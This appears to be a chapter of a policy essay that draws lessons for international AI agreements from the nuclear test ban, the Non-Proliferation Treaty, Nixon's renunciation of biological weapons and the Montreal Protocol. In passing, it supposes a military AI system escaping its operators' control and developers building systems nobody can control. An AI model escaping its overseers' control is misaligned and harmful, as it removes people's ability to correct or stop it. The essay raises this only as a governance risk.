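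The argument was ultimately about the number of visits. The early American figure was 20 a year, a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year. If inspectors had picked sites at random and the Soviet Union had carried out five secret tests in a year, 20 visits would have had about a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one, compared with 31 per cent for seven visits and 14 per cent for three. Inspectors could have improved these odds by visiting the most suspicious sites first. Even a modest risk of public exposure might also have deterred a government from testing.

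By late 1962 the gap had narrowed, partly through a misunderstanding. Khrushchev thought that an American negotiator had offered to accept between two and four inspections, and he proposed two or three. Kennedy replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the negotiator had mentioned only eight to ten, and he promised precautions against espionage on the way to a site. By April 1963 the Western request had fallen to seven. Kennedy and the British Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev in a joint letter that the difference between seven and three "should not be impossible to resolve" (U.S. State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1963).

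The United States and the Soviet Union never resolved their dispute over test-ban inspections. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies, and his suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had seen inspections as a way to open up Soviet society. Burr and Montford quote Khrushchev's later admission that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His boasts about missile production had depended on American ignorance, and an inspection that proved he wasn't testing could also have revealed how few missiles he had.

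Kennedy faced resistance at home as well. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued in April 1963 that only vigorous testing could give the United States superiority in all areas of nuclear weapons. Their testimony against a test ban treaty would probably have defeated it in the Senate. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, accepted that the Soviet Union might cheat but thought the United States would run a greater risk without a treaty.

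The solution was to leave underground tests out of the ban. Countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere from outside the testing state's territory, so a ban on those needed no inspectors. The United States had suggested such a ban several times, but Khrushchev rejected it until the late spring of 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy. Kennedy's envoy thought that Khrushchev also wanted to isolate China. On 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space. The Joint Chiefs accepted it on conditions that included further testing and better monitoring.

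The exemption made the treaty possible but much less ambitious. The superpowers stopped contaminating the atmosphere, which Burr and Montford call a significant public health success, but underground testing became routine and helped them develop new weapons. France and China refused to join and tested in the atmosphere for years. The agreement survived because neither country could overtake the superpowers by staying out. China became a nuclear power in October 1964 despite the treaty.

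Enforcement was weak even where breaches were visible. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty allowed underground tests only if radioactive debris stayed inside the testing country, but documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that American and Soviet tests sometimes sent it across borders. Both governments avoided criticising each other publicly. The treaty survived these breaches because they gave neither side a military advantage, and each had reason to want the other to keep observing it.

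### A rule for everyone else

After China's first test, President Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, whether the United States should try to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Its secret report of January 1965, since declassified, argued from American interests. New arsenals, even primitive ones in friendly countries, would complicate the balance with the Soviet Union. As they spread, the United States would lose diplomatic and military influence, and its voters might demand withdrawal from its alliances to avoid a nuclear war.

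Some officials had doubts, including Rusk, who wondered whether the United States might sometimes benefit if Japan or India had nuclear weapons to balance China's. The committee instead recommended opposing all new nuclear powers. It recognised that this would require concessions, because other countries were unlikely to hold back indefinitely while the superpowers continued their arms race.

*Blasts from the Past* (2004), by the historian Francis Gavin, treats the committee's work as an important step towards a more determined American policy. His *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) argues that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, among allies as well as enemies, became a central aim of American strategy. On this account, a country with even a few bombs could deter the United States from using its much larger conventional forces, so Washington was protecting its own freedom of action. That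 reading fits the declassified report better than a purely humanitarian one, though officials could sincerely fear nuclear war and also want to preserve their power.

The superpowers could agree on the main terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) once the United States had given up its plan for a shared European nuclear fleet. The treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, let the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons. These "nuclear-weapon states" were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promised never to build or acquire nuclear weapons, and the five promised not to help them do so.

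In return, the non-nuclear members received two promises. They could develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes with help from more advanced countries, and the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The promise on nuclear energy was easier to keep because American and Soviet suppliers wanted customers, while the promise on disarmament had no timetable. Many non-nuclear states also gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb, though this was not written into the treaty. A country that would have wanted nuclear weapons only if its rival had them was in a trust game, and a treaty that bound both could leave it safer while giving up little.

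The two superpowers, which had failed to agree on whether to allow three or seven inspection visits, now asked other countries to accept regular inspections. Non-nuclear members had to place their nuclear material under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Inspectors would check records, measure stocks and look for missing material. The five nuclear powers did not have to open their weapons programmes to inspection. This removed the main obstacle of 1946 and 1963, since neither superpower had to show its rival anything it wanted to hide.

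Any member could also withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Such a clause makes joining less risky, because a government that misjudges its neighbours can still leave. It also allows a country to acquire nuclear technology as a member and then withdraw to build weapons. The treaty was originally meant to last 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

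### What the treaty prevented

Almost every country eventually joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel did not, and all three acquired nuclear weapons, although Israel has never officially confirmed having them. Staying out exposed them to sanctions or trade restrictions at various times, but each considered its security more important, and none faced a penalty severe enough to make it disarm.

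Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it started a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s. The IAEA regularly inspected the sites Iraq had declared and missed the others until after the Gulf War of 1991. Members responded in 1997 with a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to accept it. Libya also broke its promises before it gave up its programme in 2003. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but this has not made North Korea disarm.

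Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. Scholars dispute how much of the difference the treaty explains, because the countries most willing to join were those that never wanted a bomb. Simply comparing members with non-members therefore exaggerates the treaty's effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), tried to correct for this statistically and still found that membership made countries less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is evidence that the treaty had some effect, but no statistical method can fully show what a government would have done without it.

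Gavin gives more weight to American power. Washington protected allies so that they would not need a bomb, and threatened to withdraw its support if they tried to build one. Taiwan, for example, ratified the NPT in 1970 but still pursued a weapons option, which it abandoned only after the United States intervened in the 1970s and again in 1988. Taiwan's promise was not enough by itself, but the treaty and its inspections gave Washington grounds to object. The treaty probably worked best where a powerful state was already prepared to enforce it.

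The disarmament promise has caused lasting resentment. Two senior American officials told President Carter in a 1978 memorandum, published by the National Security Archive, that a ban on all nuclear tests would strengthen the NPT. Diplomats completed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has still not entered into force. In 1968 the non-nuclear states accepted legal limits and inspections, while the nuclear powers mostly agreed not to do things that few of them wanted to do, such as giving bombs to other countries.

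### What the nuclear powers kept for themselves

This record raises an objection to any safety rule that rests on self-interest. Governments imposed licences, inspections and expensive safety standards on civilian reactors while they built weapons designed to destroy cities. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the combined American and Soviet stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. It kept growing long after the test ban and the NPT. A government that regulates AI for selfish reasons might likewise impose strict tests on companies while its armed forces develop the most dangerous systems without such tests.

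The contrast is partly misleading, because the international rules encouraged civilian nuclear power. The IAEA has a duty to promote it, and the NPT offered it as a reward. Domestic safety regulation did make reactors more expensive in some countries, but construction problems and weak demand for electricity also held the industry back. Still, the governments that wrote the rules kept the uses that gave them the most power.

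Self-interest also led the superpowers to limit their own weapons when those weapons endangered them. In 1962 Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that a rogue officer or a thief could not easily set one off. The test ban reduced fallout at home. In 1972 the superpowers limited missile defences and some of their missiles, once further competition seemed likely to add more expense than safety, and they relied on satellites instead of inspectors to check compliance. None of these measures required either government to give up its ability to destroy the other.

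A state therefore has reason to regulate its own dangerous technology against accidents, theft and unauthorised use, but much less reason to give up a weapon that works as intended. For AI, this distinction matters more than the one between civilian and military systems. A military AI system that escaped its operators' control could harm its owner as much as a commercial one could, the danger Katzke and Futerman emphasise. Self-interest gives a government reason to test such a system thoroughly, but does far less to protect the people the government plans to use it against.

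Secrecy makes even this limited restraint less reliable. A regulator can fine a company that hides a failed test, but a defence ministry may classify the failure and judge its own work. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both developed nuclear weapons and assessed the danger from their fallout, publicly denied harm that its own research gave it reason to suspect. Officials who want a weapon may underestimate its risks to their own country.

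### Nuclear models for an AI treaty

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) is the most direct attempt to copy the NPT. Belfield proposes an international agency to set safety standards for frontier AI and check compliance. A second agreement would bar members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that failed to meet those standards. This restriction follows the NPT's rule that members may not supply nuclear material or processing equipment to non-nuclear states without safeguards.

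Chips play the role of enriched uranium in this design, because large training runs need many of them and few companies can make them. Belfield reports that each type of equipment covered by nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in AI chip production have only one to three. Chips also become outdated quickly, so a country that left the agreement could not rely on its stockpile for long. By contrast, North Korea could leave the NPT with plutonium that would remain usable for decades.

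The scheme relies less on goodwill than the Baruch Plan did, because countries would join to keep their access to chips. It could also begin modestly. Belfield points out that the IAEA's early safeguards covered only research and small power reactors, and that its model agreement for wider inspections came more than a decade after the agency was founded. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the Baruch Plan, suggesting that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. The campaign group ControlAI puts more emphasis on sovereignty, arguing in *Cold War to Code War* that the Baruch Plan failed because countries resist giving up authority even when humanity would benefit. The Soviet Union had a more specific objection, which was that it would have to reveal its secrets while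 the United States kept the bomb.

Finke considers how countries might leave an agreement that capped the computing power used to train AI. None of the eight earlier treaties and treaty regimes Finke surveys, including the NPT, set conditions under which the whole agreement would end. Finke suggests that an AI agreement begin with a fixed period, during which a new organisation would decide what evidence of safety would justify raising the cap. A member could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, a month longer than the NPT requires.

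The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If an outsider obtained enough chips and started building, members would need to be free of the cap by the time it finished. An AI treaty with this notice period might still offer little protection. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so the notice period would use up more than half of that lead. A member that secretly prepared before giving notice could gain even more.

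The comparison is weakest on who must accept limits. The NPT let the superpowers keep their nuclear weapons and asked other states not to acquire them. A similar rule for AI might suit the United States and China if their main worry were terrorists or smaller countries with dangerous models. It would do much less to prevent loss of control, because the most advanced developers would be the most likely to build a system that nobody could control. Belfield's standards would also apply to members' own companies, but chip exporters could hardly deny chips to the United States, whose alliances sustain the export controls. Belfield also expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, whereas the NPT depended on agreement between the rival superpowers.

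Detection would also be harder. Zaidi and Dafoe note that a country can observe its rival's nuclear tests without permission, and that the nuclear supply chain is easier than AI's to control without disrupting industry. Private companies develop most AI, and the same chips serve commercial and dangerous purposes. Belfield argues that the largest training runs remain visible because they need enormous data centres, but concedes that this argument would weaken if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less computing power. If an agreement covered only what outsiders can see, such as the public release of a model, companies and armed forces could keep developing more dangerous systems in private, as the superpowers kept testing bombs underground after the test ban.

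Additional nuclear weapons also become less valuable once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, so its government can accept limits on them without fearing defeat. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which greater AI capability would stop bringing strategic benefits. If there is no such point, the leading states would have to give up more for an AI treaty than they did for the NPT.

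## Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, which spread disease among people, animals or crops, and would give up its stocks. He asked no other country for anything in return, whereas the nuclear powers asked other countries to give up a weapon that they kept for themselves. Nixon's decision may have served American interests even though the Soviet Union went on to build a very large biological arsenal in secret.

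### Pressure for a review

The US Army had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War, but they attracted little public attention until the Vietnam War, when American forces used tear gas and herbicides and critics called this chemical warfare. Nerve gas accidents added to the criticism. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah, and in July 1969 a leak on Okinawa exposed about two dozen Americans. Officials and journalists treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject, although neither accident involved germs.

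Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because, he said, he expected the administration to face criticism (Wampler, 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*). Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered the study in May. The final report, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), reached the National Security Council on 10 November, and Nixon announced his decision 15 days later.

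### What the weapons were worth

National Security Council staff summarised the study for a meeting on 30 October and reported that the United States had no coherent policy on these weapons. A small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could reliably predict its effects or confine them to the target. The agents also decayed, so the Army had to keep replacing them. Sixteen tons of wheat rust, a crop disease, cost $800,000 a year to maintain.

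The weapons were also a poor deterrent. To retaliate in kind, the United States would first have to recognise an outbreak as an attack and identify the attacker. It would then have to deliver its own agents and wait for people to fall ill, giving the enemy time to prepare its defences. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would probably have made biological ones redundant. Agents that only incapacitated people seemed useful, if at all, for a first strike on a poorly equipped enemy that could not retaliate.

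Outside experts agreed. In July 1969, 29 scientists, lawyers and disarmament specialists met in Massachusetts to discuss biological weapons. Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute, a biological research centre, told Kissinger that the group thought biological agents added nothing to the nuclear deterrent. One participant, a former ambassador to the United Nations, had proposed that the United States ban its own biological weapons and reserve the right to answer a biological attack by any other means. Nixon apparently held a similar view. His speechwriter William Safire later recalled asking him whether to keep a few biological weapons as a deterrent, and Nixon replying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

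National Security Council staff set out four options, ranging from a full arsenal to research for defence only. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported defensive research only. The choice also looked reversible. The United States could resume production quickly if it kept its researchers and held its existing plant in readiness, according to Kissinger's briefing notes for the October meeting, which the State Department later published as *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. That option did not last, because by July 1970 the Defense Department was planning to hand the plant over to the health department.

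Nixon ended the biological weapons programme just when 25 years of effort had finally succeeded, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. Wampler notes that a retired general who had led the programme claimed in 1964 that a cloud of brucellosis bacteria could halt a Soviet attack on Western Europe. The reviewers argued that a country with nuclear weapons had little need of biological weapons, however well they worked.

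### A weapon for poorer countries

Technical success could even be a reason to stop developing biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, had once toured Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory in Maryland. In the Statecraft interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls asking his guide, a colonel, why the Army was making anthrax spores. The colonel answered that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that the United States should not want a cheap substitute, because it could afford expensive weapons and most countries could not.

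The United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so it gained almost nothing from another way of killing civilians. A much weaker country might gain a great deal, because a biological arsenal, like a small nuclear one, could make Washington hesitate to intervene. Each American advance also risked showing other governments that such weapons were feasible and worth having. Meselson told a Senate committee in April 1969 that the American example could have an important and possibly decisive effect on whether other countries took up chemical and biological warfare. He pointed out in *CB weapons* that the nuclear powers were the only countries known to have substantial forces of this kind.

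It is unclear how much this argument influenced Nixon. The National Security Council's staff noted that biological agents were cheap and that virtually any industrial country could make them. But they argued against keeping the weapons because the weapons had little military value and keeping them would be very damaging politically. They did not present the spread of the weapons as a separate reason. On the day of the announcement, Kissinger told Meselson by telephone that his paper had been useful, according to a record filed with Slater's letter. Meselson's advice therefore reached the White House, but the record does not show which part of it mattered.

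### What Nixon gave up and what he kept

The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) recorded the decision. It covered chemical weapons too, and treated them very differently.

| Weapon | Value in the eyes of the reviewers | Nixon's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons of all kinds | No clear military use | Renounce all use and dispose of the stocks |
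| Lethal chemical weapons | A possible deterrent to Soviet chemical attack in Europe | Keep them for retaliation |
| Incapacitating chemical weapons | Useful only for a first strike, and none yet effective | Promise never to use them first |
| Tear gas and herbicides | Already in use in Vietnam | Keep using them |

The public criticized all of these weapons, probably tear gas and herbicides most of all because American forces were using them. Yet Nixon fully renounced only the category his advisers considered useless. Public pressure helps explain why the review took place, but the weapons' military value explains its results much better.

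Nixon extended the ban in February 1970 to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Over the next few years the Army destroyed its stocks, which included 220 pounds of anthrax, and the Defense Department planned to halve its biological research budget of about $20 million a year. But in 1975 a Senate committee learned that the CIA had kept a small collection of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in apparent violation of the president's orders.

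The decision did Nixon little political harm. No powerful industry backed the $20 million research programme, and Kissinger told Meselson that conducting the review quietly had made it hard for opponents to mobilise. Nixon also wanted credit for the decision. Wampler cites the diary of H. R. Haldeman, the White House chief of staff, which records that Nixon had Kissinger tell the staff that President Johnson could never have achieved as much. Nixon thought this would give "our house liberals something to think about". Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan, in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009), also describe a mixture of military, diplomatic and domestic motives.

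### A convention without inspectors

In the summer of 1969, Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. The National Security Council's staff pointed out that the United States could support it only by limiting itself to defensive research, so Nixon's decision removed the main obstacle to American support. The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning chemical weapons too, but dropped this demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. The US Senate delayed its approval until the end of 1974, partly because of a dispute over whether an older agreement, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, outlawed tear gas and herbicides in war.

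Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promised never to develop, produce or keep biological agents in types or quantities that had no peaceful or protective purpose. They also agreed to destroy any stocks they had or convert them to peaceful use. But the convention set up no body to inspect them. A member that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of itself.

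The parties accepted the treaty's lack of inspections partly because inspection would have been very difficult. A laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample, using much the same equipment as a vaccine factory, so inspectors could not have counted biological weapons as they might count missiles. The Soviet Union had also long opposed foreign inspectors on its territory.

The United States also needed inspection less than it did for a nuclear test ban. Suppose a Soviet biological arsenal would do 4 units of harm to American security. An American arsenal would not reduce that harm, because nuclear weapons already provided the deterrent, and it would add 1 unit in expense and political damage.

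| | Soviet Union complies | Soviet Union cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **United States renounces** | 0 | −4 |
| **United States keeps its weapons** | −1 | −5 |

The payoffs shown are for the United States only. It does better by renouncing the weapons whether or not the Soviet Union complies, so this is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a trust game. The United States would still prefer Soviet compliance, and knowing about a breach would help it prepare vaccines. But it would not rebuild its arsenal in response, so it had little reason to reject a treaty that provided no way to detect a breach.

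### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that the government set up around 1973. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Outsiders knew very little about this. *Biological Weapons Disarmament*, written after the convention took effect, claimed that the treaty and the American renunciation had "essentially ended apprehension" that disease might become an accepted weapon of war.

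Soviet leaders may have believed that the United States was cheating too. Wampler suggests that news of the CIA's stockpile helped to motivate the Soviet programme, but the stockpile became public only in 1975, when the Soviet expansion was already under way, so the news cannot explain how the expansion began. Wampler also suggests that American defensive research aroused suspicion because it left room for work on offensive uses. Nixon's memorandum allowed research into the offensive properties of germs where defence required it. A treaty with inspectors might have calmed these suspicions, or at least deprived the Soviet Union of an excuse.

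The first strong evidence of a breach came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States accused them of breaking the convention but could not prove it, and Meselson himself found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme.

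The Russian government admitted the violation only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the offensive programme had continued and ordered it to stop. He also said that military work had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk, and an investigation led by Meselson later traced them to the plant. In a joint statement with the United States and Britain that September, Russia confirmed that it had ended offensive research and agreed to let foreign experts visit non-military sites. The visits lapsed within a few years, and Russia's military laboratories remained closed to foreign experts.

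Members of the convention later negotiated a protocol to add monitoring, but the United States rejected it in July 2001. According to Wampler, the George W. Bush administration doubted that the protocol could verify compliance and feared that it would expose biodefence research and companies' confidential information. The United States had wanted the ban in 1972 even without inspectors, but by 2001 it already had the ban, and inspections would have placed new burdens on its own laboratories and companies.

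### Did the United States gain?

As far as anyone knows, the Soviet Union never used its secret arsenal against the United States or gained any political advantage from it. A weapon cannot frighten an opponent who does not know about it, and open threats would have exposed the violation and risked nuclear retaliation. The United States saved the cost of a matching programme and could press other countries to follow its example. A strong state can therefore gain from banning a weapon that would help weaker states, even if its main rival cheats, as long as it can deter that rival by other means.

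That condition has limits, because nuclear retaliation deters only an attacker whom the victim can identify. The National Security Council's staff warned in 1969 that a secret biological attack might kill many Americans, and that the United States could do little about it beyond public health measures and perhaps better warning devices. Although the United States had avoided an arms race, the Soviet programme left behind dangerous stocks and thousands of scientists with rare skills. Wampler considers this legacy at least as serious a problem as control of the Russian nuclear stockpile.

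It is also uncertain how many weaker states the ban restrained. Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but still filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the Gulf War of 1991. Most countries never tried to build biological weapons, but many may not have wanted them. Transcend's *The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man’s Atomic Bomb* argues that they are a bad substitute for nuclear weapons because their effects are uncertain, defences exist, and an attacker depends on secrecy and surprise. If so, weaker states had less reason to want a cheap equaliser of this kind than Meselson feared, and the United States gained less by discouraging it.

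A more damaging objection is that the renunciation was easy. Nixon gave up weapons that nearly all his advisers thought worthless, and kept the chemical weapons that some of them valued. The United States agreed to abolish its chemical weapons only in 1993, after the Cold War, in a treaty that also bound other countries and provided for international inspections. The 1969 decision is therefore weak evidence that a state would unilaterally give up a technology it values, and governments value frontier AI for both economic and military uses.

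The case is more relevant to AI that a powerful state does not need, such as commercial models that could help a stranger design a pathogen. A rule against these models would serve American interests even if China had no such rule.

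## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

Biological weapons were of little use to the United States, but chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were worth about a billion dollars a year to the companies that made them. These cheap, non-toxic chemicals cooled refrigerators and air conditioners, propelled aerosol sprays, and helped manufacturers make foam and clean electronics. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their production and use of CFCs, and soon after to stop altogether. The United States pushed hard for the treaty, although President Ronald Reagan generally opposed new regulation.

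CFCs are so stable that some last for a century or more. They drift up into the stratosphere, where they break apart and release chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules, because the reaction leaves it unchanged. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer and cataracts. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described this danger in 1974. Researchers had already estimated that losing 1 per cent of the ozone would cause 7,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year.

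### Why Reagan's government wanted a treaty

American consumers reacted to the news by cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in most aerosols. European governments refused to do the same, partly to protect companies such as Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the ban.

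Reagan's officials at first regretted the American ban on CFC aerosols. In 1982, some told foreign negotiators that the United States would not have imposed it if it had known in 1977 what it had since learned. But in 1983, under a new head of the EPA, the government began asking other countries to ban the sprays too. As the law professor Cass Sunstein (2007) points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, foreign bans would have protected Americans at almost no extra cost, because they had already given up the sprays.

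Two later events made a broader treaty more attractive. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. In the United States, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to regulate CFCs, and a settlement required the agency to reach a decision. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* claims that the Reagan administration knew American companies would be at a disadvantage if only they had to stop using CFCs. NRDC has an interest in taking credit, but DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had the same worry.

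Reagan's advisers still disagreed. The EPA wanted strict controls, but the White House budget office doubted they were worthwhile. The Senate voted 80–2 for a prompt cut of at least half. According to one senior participant, a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers settled the argument. It found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, using either the EPA's or the industry's cost estimate.

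Sunstein takes the EPA's figures for the treaty from a book by the economist Scott Barrett. The table below compares them with Sunstein's estimates for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. All figures are for the United States only, in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.

| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with other countries | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
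| Montreal, United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, with other countries | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto, United States alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

On these figures, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. It still had good reason to want a treaty, because other countries' participation added $2.2 trillion to its benefits. Acting alone would mostly have delayed the damage to the ozone layer. The EPA expected the layer to shrink by 50 per cent by 2100 without controls, 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 per cent under the treaty.

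The table omits one case, in which other countries cut CFCs and the United States does not. The United States would have saved $21 billion, so free-riding would have left it better off only if the extra protection Americans got from their own country's cuts was worth less than that. This seems unlikely, because the United States was one of the world's largest users of CFCs and its refusal might also have caused the treaty to collapse.

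The size of the benefits is open to doubt. The EPA counted deaths up to 2165 and gave considerable weight to people not yet born. Sunstein also gives rough worldwide figures, based on a Canadian study that stopped at 2060. These put the benefits at about $1.1 trillion, less than a third of what the EPA expected for the United States alone, and the costs at $235 billion. In *Doomsday Déjà vu*, Lieberman argues that the danger was much less serious than governments had claimed and that the costs were substantial. But even if the EPA overstated the benefits of acting alone by a factor of 65, the United States would still have broken even, provided the agency's cost estimate was right.

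### Why the same country rejected Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The American target was a 7 per cent cut, which would have meant using less fossil fuel throughout the economy. By one prominent estimate, the treaty would have lowered global temperatures in 2100 by only 0.03°C. China, India and other developing countries had no targets, and gases already in the air would have kept warming the planet.

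Kyoto would have cost the United States about 15 times as much as Montreal and brought roughly one three-hundredth of the benefit. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol but never asked the Senate to ratify it.

European governments changed sides too, and Sunstein thinks self-interest explains much of this. Britain had resisted controls on CFCs, which were an important export. It supported Kyoto, which required it to cut emissions by 8 per cent when they had already fallen by 5 per cent. Russia only had to keep its emissions to their 1990 level. They had dropped by 30 per cent as its economy shrank, so it could sell the unused allowance.

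The Kyoto figures are more disputed than the Montreal figures. In *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, Barrett (1998) calculated that the treaty's worldwide benefits should exceed its costs if countries made the cuts as cheaply as possible, whereas Sunstein's figures show a worldwide loss. In objections published with the 2008 version of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw argued that the comparison played down the differences between the two problems and relied too heavily on cost-benefit analysis. Sunstein argues that American officials broadly believed that Montreal was a bargain and Kyoto was not, and that this belief shaped what they did. He does not claim that the estimates were correct.

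The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* also objects that national totals of costs and benefits are a poor guide to what politicians will do. A policy can benefit a country as a whole and still fail if the losers are well organised. The CFC producers were well organised and had opposed regulation for a decade.

### DuPont changes sides

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of America's capacity to produce CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised in 1975 to stop making them if credible research showed a serious threat, but it also lobbied against restrictions and emphasised how uncertain the science was. In September 1986 it publicly supported an international limit on production, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

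DuPont's managers said they had followed the science. In 1986 two of the company's scientists calculated that growing production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every assumption they tested. In March 1988 a panel set up by NASA reported that the ozone layer over the northern hemisphere had already thinned by 1.7 to 3 per cent. DuPont decided on its phase-out within a week. One executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the decision's financial effect that week.

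Maxwell and Briscoe think that DuPont had no need to discuss it, because the company had effectively chosen in 1986 to move to substitutes. CFCs were no longer very profitable. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories, and prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the engineering skill to make them. But customers would not buy them while CFCs remained on sale, so DuPont needed a worldwide limit to create a market for them.

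Sunstein, drawing on Edward Parson's history of ozone policy, gives more weight to technical progress, saying companies changed their position apparently because they were getting better at making safe substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe describe that progress as limited, since DuPont had cut off funding for the research in the early 1980s. Neither account supports the popular theory that DuPont wanted a ban because its patents were about to expire. The patents had expired in the 1940s, according to *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith 1998).

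The company also feared that the United States would again regulate CFCs on its own. By 1986, Joe Steed, one of the two DuPont scientists, and the head of the industry's lobbying group both believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to make the change, while the EPA wanted it done within ten. A treaty offered a slower timetable and would bind European companies too. DuPont backed the treaty only after American officials assured it that its European competitors would gain no advantage.

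This fear best explains the timing of DuPont's change of position, because the chance to sell substitutes had existed since the late 1970s and scientists were still arguing in 1986 about what had caused the Antarctic hole. DuPont could afford to give in because it had substitutes to sell. The evidence on ozone influenced the company directly, through its own scientists, and also made regulation more likely. Even then, DuPont asked for only a freeze on production when the American government was proposing a 95 per cent cut. Companies that expect rules at home, including the AI companies that have come to support regulation, have a similar reason to want those rules applied to everyone.

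The profits were less certain than DuPont had hoped. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning, or stopped cleaning their circuit boards, instead of waiting for a new chemical. Congress taxed the extra profits that producers made on CFCs as supplies shrank. It also restricted HCFCs, a group of substitutes, because they damaged ozone too, though much less than CFCs.

### How the treaty worked

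The protocol required rich countries to cut CFCs by 50 per cent by 1998, a compromise between the American proposal and the freeze that European governments wanted. It limited consumption as well as production, and defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country therefore could not meet its target by closing its factories and buying CFCs abroad.

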